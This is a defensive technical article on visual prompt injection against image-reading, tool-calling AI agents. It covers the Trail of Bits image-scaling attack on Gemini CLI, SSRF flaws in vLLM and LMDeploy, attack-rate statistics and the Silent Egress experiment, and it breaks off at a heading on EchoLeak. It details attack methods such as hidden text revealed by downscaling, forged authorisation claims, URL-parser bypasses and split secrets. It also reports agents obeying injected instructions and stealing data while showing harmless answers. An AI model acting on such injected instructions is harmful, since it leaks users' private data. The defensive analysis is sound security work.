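# Security controls outside the model for AI systems that read images and call tools

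## How text in a picture can become an action

An AI application consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. The software gathers the model's input, which may include photographs and screenshots as well as words, and acts on the model's output. Many applications let the model make tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "fetch this address" or "click here", that other software carries out. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes through tool calls.

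Prompt injection is text or other content from an outside party that a model treats as an instruction. In visual prompt injection, that content arrives in an image, such as a screenshot. A successful injection produces a bad answer if the model can only write, but it may send a file or delete a record if the model can also call tools. Developers train their models to resist injection, with considerable success in 2026. Many also put controls in the surrounding software, such as a list of permitted web addresses or a requirement that a person approve an action before it runs. Whether these controls work does not depend on how the model interpreted the picture.

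### An invoice with an extra line

Take a firm that uses an AI assistant for its accounts. The assistant has three tools: one writes entries in the ledger, one looks up customer records and one fetches web addresses. A supplier's invoice arrives as a photograph, and a clerk asks the assistant to enter it in the ledger. Below the payment terms, in the same type, someone has printed a further line. It directs the reader to open a certain web address and forward the firm's customer records there. The clerk may overlook the line or take it for boilerplate. (In some attacks no clerk could see it, because the text becomes legible only after software has shrunk the image.)

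The application sends the photograph to the model together with the clerk's request. Most models that accept images cut the picture into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, the same form they use for pieces of text. The model then processes the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the patches of the photograph as one sequence. No earlier step marks the contents of the invoice as data rather than instructions. In a Microsoft study, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of injection as operating "through the pixels". A filter that cleans incoming text misses the attack because the words are only pixels until the model reads the picture.

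If the printed line has worked, the model's output contains a tool call the clerk never wanted. A tool call is only a request. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude models operate a desktop, a request to click consists of the name "left_click" and a pair of coordinates, with a marker to show that the model has stopped and is waiting for a result. The model has no direct connection to the desktop, so the developer's application reads the request, performs the click in an environment the developer controls, and returns the outcome, often as a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

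The theft takes two rounds. In the first, the model requests the customer records, and the application looks them up and adds them to the context, the material the model works from. In the second, the model requests the attacker's address, with the records written into the request. Once the application sends that request, the records have gone, even if the attacker's server never replies. Security engineers call this unauthorized transfer of private data exfiltration. The assistant may well still enter the invoice correctly, so the clerk sees a finished job and has no reason to look further.

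### Who is entitled to give orders

When a program asks an operating system to open a file, the request carries an identity, and the system looks up what that identity may do. A model's context has no equivalent. Developers label parts of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to give those labels weight. But the labels are also input, and their effect on the output is a learned tendency. They are also coarse. The photographed invoice is part of the clerk's message, so the attacker's line in it is labeled as coming from the clerk.

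Having the model disregard every instruction it finds in a document would not help either, because invoices are full of legitimate ones, such as to pay by the thirtieth, quote this reference or use this account. The clerk wants the assistant to act on some of them. Which ones depends on the clerk's intentions and the firm's habits, and the context contains very little about either. Jones and colleagues list the failure to track where input came from as an architectural flaw of computer-use agents. They worked mainly on OpenAI's Operator and found similar weaknesses in several other unnamed systems.

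Attackers can simply claim that an action is authorised. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting, but partway through it says the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve and process employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research across the day's emails. OpenAI compares such messages to social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking their own organisation's rules. It argues that detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

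The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The accounts assistant fits this description closely. It has permission to read customer records and reach the internet, and whoever printed the invoice can get it to do both without having either permission inside the firm's systems.

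Hardy's remedy was to combine the name of a thing with the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a "capability", an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it, and the user had no such token for the billing file. The compiler received the billing file's name in a field reserved for file names, but an assistant receives the attacker's instructions in ordinary language, mixed with everything else. Any capabilities therefore have to be held by the software around the assistant.

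Source-sink analysis, a method borrowed from the study of conventional software, shows where controls outside the model should intervene. As OpenAI applies it to agents, an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the accounts office, the photograph is the source and the web-fetching tool is the sink. The firm can stop the attack by removing either one or by cutting the path between them. It cannot remove the source, because the assistant's job is to read strangers' invoices. In conventional code, an analyst can trace the path variable by variable and show that certain inputs never reach certain operations. Inside a model, however, any part of the context may affect any part of the output, so it is prudent to assume that the photograph may influence every later tool call. The remaining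 option is to intervene at the sink.

### Between the proposal and the act

The sink is within reach because the model only proposes. Between the moment it writes "fetch this address" and the moment a request leaves the building, the application's code runs, and that code can decline. A component that can refuse a tool call whatever the model says is an enforcement point. For the accounts assistant it might be a few lines in front of the fetching tool which compare the requested host with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations from which everything absent is refused. The printed line may have persuaded the model completely. The comparison comes out the same. (Other designs intervene earlier and fix the plan of action before the model sees any screen.)

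That comparison is a deterministic check, meaning a fixed rule that gives the same answer for the same input. A probabilistic check relies on the judgement of a model or classifier, which is usually right but sometimes wrong in ways nobody can list in advance. A check can run outside the model and still be probabilistic, as with a classifier on a separate server. OpenAI reports that "AI firewalls", products that sit between an agent and the outside world and try to identify malicious inputs, do not usually catch fully developed attacks.

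A deterministic check can still be wrong. The allowlist examines only the host name. If the firm has listed a file-sharing service on which anyone can open an account, the attacker can open one, and the check will pass the stolen records every time. A classifier that reads the whole exchange might have flagged that a ledger entry should not need the customer database. The advantages of a fixed rule are that an engineer can find its failure by reading it, and that it limits the damage however persuasive the attacker is. OpenAI compares this to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds, whose employer expects customers to lie now and then and so uses a system that caps the refunds.

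### The case for relying on the model

There is still a serious argument for putting most of the effort into the model, because fixed rules also block legitimate work. An assistant that can reach only three hosts cannot look up an unfamiliar supplier, and each such refusal gives the firm a reason to loosen the list. A model that recognises the printed line as out of place does not restrict the clerk's work, and it may also catch attacks that a list of allowed hosts cannot stop. If the extra line had been an instruction to enter a different bank account for the supplier, the attack would have needed only the ledger tool, which the task requires. The false account number would look like any other, so detecting the attack would require understanding the invoice.

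OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to get the assistant to pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts it knows of fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an automated attacker that produces harder training material. The attacker is a model trained through self-play to search for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release. OpenAI says it built the attacker because existing methods of attack-testing did not scale and its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests.

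Anthropic's documentation says that, as a second layer, classifiers automatically scan the computer-use tool's output, including screenshots, for likely injections. When a classifier flags one, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it, but it does not block the action, so the decision stays with the model. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off, for instance when no person is present. Anthropic advises developers to isolate the model from sensitive data and actions whether or not the classifiers are on, because commands in web pages or images may override the user's.

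Layers of this sort can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. Anthropic tested its models in a browser against an attacker that adapted to what it observed, with 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding figures were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%. For each model, the improved safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded, without using a list of permitted sites.

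### Attack rates in 2025 and 2026

In an early study, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) placed misleading pop-ups on the screens of agents built on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present. Because this figure counts steps, a single agent that clicks repeatedly can raise it substantially. The clicks did no harm, since the researchers had not connected the pop-ups to anything harmful. The default attacker also knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess this from the screen, the average fell to about a third. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

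Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-BENCH*, tested whether eight agents would carry out an attacker's instructions. They rebuilt five services, including Amazon, Booking.com and an email client, and planted visible malicious instructions in advertisements, chat messages and emails. In each of the 306 cases, an agent receives a harmless task and works without supervision in a sandbox containing mock private files. Three language models then vote on whether it attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it. On the worst platforms, attacks deceived computer-use agents in up to 51% of cases and browser-only agents in up to 100%. The results don't all depend on vision, because the planted text was also in the pages' code, where some browser agents read it. Agents were more likely to adopt a malicious task the more it resembled the user's task. This is relevant to the invoice, because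 sending records to a "verification service" resembles an accounts assistant's ordinary work.

Both studies are now dated. None of the models in the pop-up study is current, and developers have since begun to publish attack rates in their system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. The February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reported from the system card that all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. On a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

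The figures were far better by the summer. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reported that browser attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some conditions.

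OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive in material that a tool supplies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August results for GPT-5.6 Sol in which about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. The poisoned invoice is much closer to an indirect attack, since a stranger wrote the instruction and the clerk only passed it on.

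These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies because the tests differ in their attackers and in how many tries they allow, and the averages do not separate photographs from emails or code. Even zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are treated as independent samples of what attackers would try. Harder tests also keep appearing. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks by the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark that does.

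### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can send another invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 2.87% of attacks on GPT-6 Sol still succeeding, the formula gives an even chance of a breach after 24 attempts and about a 95% chance after 100. If only one attack in a thousand succeeded, an attacker would need roughly 700 attempts for an even chance, which is a small number for someone who sends invoices automatically.

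Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how much the formula overestimates their success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for "very strong" attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, which start at 17.8%, allow the same comparison.

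| Model and setting | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that a single average combines easy and hard scenarios. Some are breached within a few attempts, while others resist every attempt, so extra attempts on those are wasted. This helps the defender somewhat, but most of the tested scenarios were still breached eventually, and the figure for Opus 4.6 with safeguards on was 57.1% after 200 attempts. Newer models start from much lower rates, but Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 covers only 15 attempts, and an attacker can make more.

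An attacker can also target many firms at once. If a doctored invoice succeeds one time in a thousand, sending it to 5,000 companies yields five breaches on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Anyone who can buy access to the same model can test images in private until one works, then send it once. The clerk's firm would not see the failed attempts, and the published average success rate would be a poor guide to its risk.

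An allowlist refuses the thousandth request to an unlisted host just as it refuses the first, however the attacker rewords the invoice. A persistent attacker may still find a gap in the list, and one listed host that accepts uploads from strangers would be enough.

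## Gemini CLI: an image that triggered calendar access without approval

The poisoned invoice is an invented example, but researchers have carried out a similar theft on a real product. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command-line interface (CLI), a window in which people type commands and read text. Programmers mainly use it to write and run code, but it can also work with outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server.

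Trail of Bits connected Gemini CLI to the MCP server of Zapier, a company that links online services to one another. In the demonstration, a user gives Gemini CLI an ordinary-looking picture. Shrinking the picture before it reaches the model reveals text that the user could not see in the original. The model treats the text as an instruction and calls Zapier's tools, which email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI does not ask the user to approve these calls.

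### How shrinking a picture can reveal text

Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 leaves one pixel for every 16 in the original. The simplest method keeps one of the 16 and discards the rest. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend neighbouring pixels, but they give some of them much more weight than others.

This hardly matters in most photographs, because neighbouring pixels are similar and the copy looks like the original. But fine, regular detail can turn into a different pattern, an effect called aliasing. A striped shirt on television, for example, can shimmer with bands that are not in the cloth, because the camera samples the stripes too coarsely. Below a certain sampling rate, defined by the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, quite different patterns can yield the same samples. Someone who knows how a product shrinks images can therefore prepare one that looks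 harmless at full size and shows something else when small.

Researchers had already used this technique against earlier computer-vision systems, which required every image to be the same size. An attacker has to design the image for the method the product uses to shrink it, and the same method works differently in different software libraries, so Trail of Bits first had to work out what each product used.

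It succeeded with several besides Gemini CLI:

- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, the interface through which other programs use the model, reached with a command-line tool called llm
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, running a Gemini model
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Trail of Bits describes a theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. It expects other products to be vulnerable too, and suggests phones and other small devices may be worse affected because they more often impose a fixed image size.

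### The setting that removed the question

Gemini CLI has an enforcement point that could have stopped the theft. According to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, the application wraps every MCP tool in code that decides, before a call runs, whether to ask the user. That code first checks the server's "trust" setting. If the setting is true, the code skips the question for every tool on that server. If it is false, which is the default, the code looks for an earlier approval of the tool or the server. If it finds none, it asks the user, who can run the call once, always allow that tool, always allow that server, or cancel.

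Trail of Bits used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which set "trust" to true. This overrode Google's default, under which Gemini CLI asks the user for approval before calling a tool. Only the model's own judgement could then stop the hidden text from triggering calendar access. Trail of Bits published a video of the attack working but did not publish a success rate.

In the demonstration, Zapier's server correctly carried out a request that originated with whoever made the picture. The setting's name suggests that it concerns whether Zapier is honest and its software sound, and both may well be true. Google advises users to trust only servers they completely control, which would protect them from a malicious server but not from this attack. A mail tool that the user had written herself would also have sent the calendar data. In Hardy's terms, that tool would be a confused deputy,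 even though its owner was honest.

A single switch also covers both reading a calendar entry, which discloses nothing to outsiders, and sending an email, which can disclose everything the model has read. For finer control, Gemini CLI lets users list the tools that a server may or may not offer. One of Google's examples removes the tool for sending Gmail messages from a Google Workspace server. The model cannot call a tool that the application has removed, whatever an image contains. Someone who wanted only answers about her schedule would not miss the email tool, but she would need to know what the remaining tools can do, since a calendar tool that invites guests can also send information out.

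### A different picture, and an unapproved action

The demonstration combined two failures that can occur separately. First, the model received a different picture from the one the user saw. Gemini CLI offered no preview, and SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out that this makes an attack harder to discover. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original rather than the version the model received. That may be worse than showing nothing, because a careful user could inspect the picture and conclude that it was safe.

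The other failure was that words in an image could start a sensitive action. This can happen even when the user sees the same words as the model, as the clerk does in the invoice attack. If Gemini CLI had asked before using Zapier, the hidden text could still have made the model misdescribe the picture, but the model could not have sent the calendar data without the user's consent.

### Making the two pictures match

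Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. The application rejects any image whose width or height exceeds a set maximum. This check is deterministic and does not depend on anyone's attention. If no later component alters the image, the model receives exactly what the user supplied, so the scaling attack cannot work.

The limit would inconvenience people with ordinary phone photographs, which may exceed it. They would have to shrink their pictures themselves, and a user who doesn't open the result could upload a picture in which the hidden text has reappeared. Developers who send images to another company's API may not know whether that company resizes them again. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the seemingly easier fix of switching to a shrinking method that is harder to exploit, because the attacks are not restricted to the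 three common methods.

Trail of Bits recommends that any product that has to resize images show the user the exact image the model receives, even in command-line and API tools. A program that cannot display images could save the resized copy and print its location. In the demonstration, a preview would have revealed the text before the model acted on it, if Gemini CLI had waited for the user to look.

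A preview doesn't block anything by itself, so it helps only if the viewer notices the instruction. A clerk who takes the extra line on an invoice for boilerplate will probably do the same when it appears in a preview. Even an attentive viewer may miss the instruction in some images. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports on an attack called InkJect, in which the company DeepKeep hid an instruction in a picture that looks blank to people and showed that it could make a model create an extra administrator. A preview would expose such text only if resizing, or some other change the software makes, makes it visible.

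Images can also reach a model without anyone uploading them, because an MCP tool can return one in its result. Gemini CLI passes that image to the model and notes its arrival in a summary for the user. A computer-use agent takes hundreds of screenshots, and no one is likely to compare them with what was on the screen. A size limit is therefore more practical than a preview for these agents, as long as the developer applies it to images from tools as well as uploads.

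### Asking before a sensitive call

Both remedies address the mismatch, so neither would help with the invoice. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a broader rule that no input, especially text within an image, should be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. The rule applies to the proposed action, so it works the same way whether the action was prompted by text that appears only after resizing, text plainly visible in the image, or a sentence in an email.

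This generality is valuable because attackers keep finding new ways to put instructions in images. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) describes July research in which a seemingly harmless image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. A rule that a person must approve outgoing messages does not need rewriting for each new technique, whereas an image-handling fix for one technique may not stop the next.

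An approval prompt would probably have stopped the calendar attack. The user had just supplied a picture, so a request to email her calendar data to a stranger would have looked out of place. She might not have noticed the attacker's address if she had asked the assistant to share her schedule with several people and the address was on the list. Approval prompts only protect users if they show the actual recipient and data, and if users read them.

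Someone also has to decide which calls are sensitive. If Gemini CLI requires approval for every harmless lookup, users will want to stop the prompts, and they can do so from the prompt itself by choosing "always allow this server." That choice has much the same effect as the "trust" setting, so a user who makes it to get through a tedious task is open to the attack Trail of Bits demonstrated, even if the original configuration was safe.

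### Defaults since August 2025

Zapier's standard setup no longer includes the configuration that made the theft possible. Zapier now tells users to connect its server with a command that omits Gemini CLI's "trust" option, so the application follows Google's default and asks before running a call. Anyone who installed the server with the old configuration should still check the settings file, because a new setup command does not by itself change an existing file.

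Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* record that in December 2025 users gained the ability to save "always allow" decisions, so one hasty approval can last much longer. But in January 2026 Google made folders untrusted by default, and *Trusted Folders* explains that Gemini CLI does not connect to any MCP server in an untrusted folder. This helps someone who opens a stranger's project, since a project can carry its own settings file. It would not have stopped the calendar theft if the user had been working in a trusted folder. The release notes from November 2025 to August 2026 list no preview of resized images.

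A more relevant addition came in February 2026, when Google extended its policy rules to cover whole groups of MCP servers. Under Google's *Policy engine*, a rule can allow a tool call, deny it or require the user's approval, and a single rule can demand approval for every call to every MCP server. If the application is running with nobody present, it treats such a rule as a refusal. When rules conflict, the one with the highest rank wins:

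rank = tier + priority / 1000

The priority is a whole number from 0 to 999. Users' rules belong to tier 4 and administrators' rules to tier 5, so a user's rule can rank no higher than 4.999, below every administrator's rule. A firm can therefore set a confirmation requirement that employees' own rules cannot override. Google does not explain what happens when a rule requires approval but the server's "trust" setting waives it, so administrators should test that combination before relying on it. Google also warns that an underscore in a server's name can make a policy fail without an error message, even if the rule looks correct.

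In April 2026 Google fixed another conflict between controls. *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), in GitLab's security advisory database, describes ways to bypass Gemini CLI's folder trust and tool allowlists. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an automatic mode called "yolo" ignored the allowlist in the user's settings and ran every tool call, including shell commands. A stranger could exploit this by submitting a report to a software project that used Gemini CLI to process reports. As in the calendar case, a setting that reduced approval prompts also removed a protection.

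Google has described sandboxing, which confines programs to a restricted part of the user's computer, as the centre of Gemini CLI's security. SC Media quotes Google saying this in 2025 about a different flaw, found by the security company Tracebit. It also reports Tracebit's observation that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. The calendar theft could have happened even in a sandbox that let Gemini CLI reach Zapier, because the calendar and the mail service were both online.

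Most of these settings now matter mainly to organisations and developers. In May, Google (2026) announced that it was moving to a successor, Antigravity CLI, but would keep Gemini CLI available to business customers and holders of paid API keys. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving individual accounts, including those of paying AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, on 18 June 2026.

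## Image loaders and Microsoft 365 Copilot: how lists of permitted hosts work and fail

Unlike an approval prompt, a list of permitted hosts doesn't need a person to approve each request, so it suits a tool that fetches web pages many times a day. Writing a program that correctly checks whether an address belongs to a listed host is harder than it looks. Even if the check is correct, data can leak through a listed host that forwards what it receives.

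### From the printed line to a connection

Suppose the extra line on the supplier's invoice includes a web address, either printed or encoded as a QR code. In both cases, the application receives a string of characters that a stranger chose. A model or text-recognition program reads the printed version and may get a character wrong. Software reads a QR code more reliably, because a decoding program turns its squares into the same characters every time. But the clerk cannot read a QR code by eye, so she cannot notice an odd host. The code may also contain something other than a web address, such as a telephone number or the password for a wireless network.

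The assistant may have a good reason to open some of these addresses, for instance to collect an invoice from a supplier's portal. Its software can check each address in this order:

1. Extract the string from the image and store it as data. Nothing fetches it yet, and no program runs it as a command.
2. Parse it once into its parts: the scheme (such as "https"), the host, the port, the path and the query, which is the text after a question mark. Every later step uses these parts and never the original string. Refuse the address if it is malformed or has a user name in front of the host.
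3. Accept only the expected schemes, normally just https. This excludes addresses that open files on the server's own disk.
4. Normalise the host and compare it exactly with the list. Normalising puts equivalent names into one form: lower case, no final dot, and foreign letters in their standard ASCII encoding, so that a Cyrillic "а" cannot pass for a Latin one.
5. Resolve the host, which means asking the domain name system (DNS) for its numerical addresses.
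6. Refuse the request if any of those addresses is private, points back to the server itself, or belongs to a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a cloud machine its settings and temporary credentials.
7. Connect to one of the numerical addresses just checked, without asking DNS again.
8. If the server replies with a redirect to another address, return to step 2 with the new one, and stop after a few redirects.

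The comparison in step 4 has to come before the lookup in step 5, because a lookup can itself leak data. The lookup may send the host name to a name server that the attacker runs, and that host name can contain a stolen password.

Steps 5 to 7 deal with a different trick. The owner of a domain controls which numerical address the name resolves to, and can give a public address when the program checks and an internal one a second later when it connects. Connecting to the checked address prevents this, and the program still verifies the server's security certificate against the host name. These steps are useful even for a short list of well-run hosts, because domains expire and change hands. They also protect applications that have to accept pictures from anywhere and so cannot use a list. Developers have to implement step 8 deliberately because many programming libraries follow redirects automatically,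 without checking the second destination.

Developers often write step 4 too loosely. Suppose the list contains one supplier, `northmill.example`, and the program tests only whether the requested host contains that text or ends with it:

| Requested host | "Contains" | "Ends with" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `northmill.example` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `northmill.example.attacker.example` | accepts | refuses | refuses |
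| `fakenorthmill.example` | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| `portal.northmill.example` | accepts | accepts | refuses |

An attacker can set up the hosts in the second and third rows for the price of a domain name. The last row is the supplier's real portal, which the exact test rejects until somebody adds it to the list. Developers often avoid adding hosts one by one by using a wildcard, an entry that covers every host under a domain. A wildcard is reasonable if the supplier controls all those hosts, but some companies rent out hosts under their domain to anyone.

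### Model servers that fetched internal addresses

Applications often give a model a picture by sending the picture's web address, and the software that runs the model downloads the file. If that software will download from any address, an outsider can make it send requests to machines the outsider can't reach directly, such as a database that has no password because its owner expected only colleagues to connect. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The server is a confused deputy whose authority comes from its position inside the network. The download happens before the model receives the picture, so training the model to resist injection doesn't prevent this attack.

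vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, had this weakness in its media loader. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how the loader fetched images, audio and video from whatever host a request named, including internal ones. In a cluster of cooperating servers, an attacker could have used it to report false load figures to a management service, which might then have made bad scaling decisions or shut the system down.

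Version 0.11.0 addressed this by adding an option to list the permitted media hosts. vLLM's *Security* guide recommends using it and also suggests turning off redirects so that they cannot bypass the list. The operator has to choose both settings, so a server without a list still has no host restriction.

The list itself then turned out to have a gap, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) dates to 28 January. The code in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) breaks the rule in step 2. One library parsed the address and supplied the host for the comparison. The loader then passed the original string to a second library, which parsed it again before connecting. The two libraries follow different standards for web addresses and handle backslashes differently. An attacker could therefore write an address in which the first library found a permitted host and the second found a forbidden one.

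vLLM's developers switched the check to the parser that the second library used. That did not protect the asynchronous version of the loading function, which connected through another library with yet another parser. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) shows the two readings side by side. The checking parser found the permitted host, while the connecting parser took that host's name for a user name and went to the attacker's server. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, appeared on 9 March 2026, and version 0.17.0 closed the gap.

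According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753*, a separate part of vLLM that processes requests in batches would fetch any web address in its input file, without validation or host restrictions, from version 0.16.0 until 0.19.0. A list of permitted hosts for the main server would have given no protection there.

Two of these flaws arose between the check and the connection, and the third arose because a second route had no check. None of the three came from a bad choice of hosts. Developers can avoid both kinds of flaw by having the whole program use one function that parses and checks each URL and then connects. Alternatively, they can send all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a separate server that checks each connection against the list before making it.

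LMDeploy, a similar toolkit developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, had no list of permitted hosts. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026) reproduces the code of LMDeploy's image loader, which checked only that an address began with "http" before fetching it. By default, the server also accepted connections on every network interface and did not require a key. Orca Security, which found the flaw, warned that attackers could obtain cloud credentials, but its published demonstration shows only that the server makes the request. NVD's *CVE-2026-33626*, published on 20 April 2026, lists version 0.12.3 as the fixed version.

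The security company Sysdig set up a honeypot, a decoy server running the vulnerable software. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page, though a less visible notice had been public for three days. In eight minutes the attacker sent ten requests, including attempts to fetch cloud credentials and to find databases on the same machine. One request made the server contact an outside address, which would confirm that the server could reach the internet. A single session on a decoy doesn't show how common such attacks were, but Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concluded that the advisory had been detailed enough to work from.

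The fix Orca suggested in the advisory covers steps 3, 5 and 6. It checks the scheme, resolves the host and refuses five ranges of internal addresses. But the function returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a loader that then fetches the original address will resolve the name again and may follow an unchecked redirect. Sysdig reports that the check in version 0.12.3 blocks every internal address the intruder tried, though an attacker who controls a domain and its DNS answers would be a harder test.

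Controls outside the application can limit the harm from mistakes like these. Sysdig particularly recommends requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which releases credentials only to programs that first obtain a token. Getting the token takes a different type of request, which an image loader that can only fetch addresses cannot make. This requirement protects the credentials but not a database on the same machine.

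Network egress rules are firewall rules about which outside destinations a machine may contact. They cover more than an image loader's list of permitted hosts, and they apply to the actual connection, so disagreements between parsers do not affect them. Sysdig advises letting a model server reach only its model storage and its logging service. A server under that rule cannot download customers' pictures from the open web. An operator who needs those pictures can have a separate machine, with no credentials and no other internal machines on its network, download them and pass on the files.

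### Warnings in the prompt and limits on the network

In the invoice attack, the request goes to a server outside the firm. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how well different controls stop such requests. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and placed a secret in its context. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software automatically fetched the page, which contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server.

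The instruction appeared in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The page arrived directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of these 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a safety check that read only the answer would have missed the theft. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

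The researchers then took one combination, in which the body of the page asked for the whole secret, and tried different defences in 30 runs each:

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Host allowlist | 100% | 0% |
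| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

In the allowlist row, the model obeyed the attacker in every run, but no data got out. The warning and the tags, used together, failed in more than half the runs.

The zero results for the three filters are weaker evidence than they appear. Lan and colleagues call the first filter "redirect detection", but it refuses numerical addresses, certain domain endings and paths that contain words such as "collect" or "steal". The example requests in the study go to a path named "collect", and an attacker who knew of the filter would choose another name. With the filter for random-looking values, the model never tried to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. The researchers suggest that the model avoids such values when monitoring is active.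 That is hard to accept without further evidence, because a filter that runs after the model makes a request should not affect how often the model makes requests.

Splitting the secret also weakens filters that inspect one request at a time. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs when the instruction was to send the whole secret, but in only 26.3% when it was to send four pieces. These figures need some caution, because the study also reports a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition since those three include the first. An allowlist still blocks every piece, because they all go to the same unlisted host.

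Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the standing instructions were minimal, and current large models resist injection far better than the small one tested. The percentages for the warning and the tags are therefore limited evidence about other systems. The allowlist result depends instead on the destination, and the researchers deliberately chose one that no reasonable list would include. They note that a real attacker could use a compromised legitimate site, or a trusted site that redirects visitors anywhere.

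### EchoLeak: a permitted service as a relay

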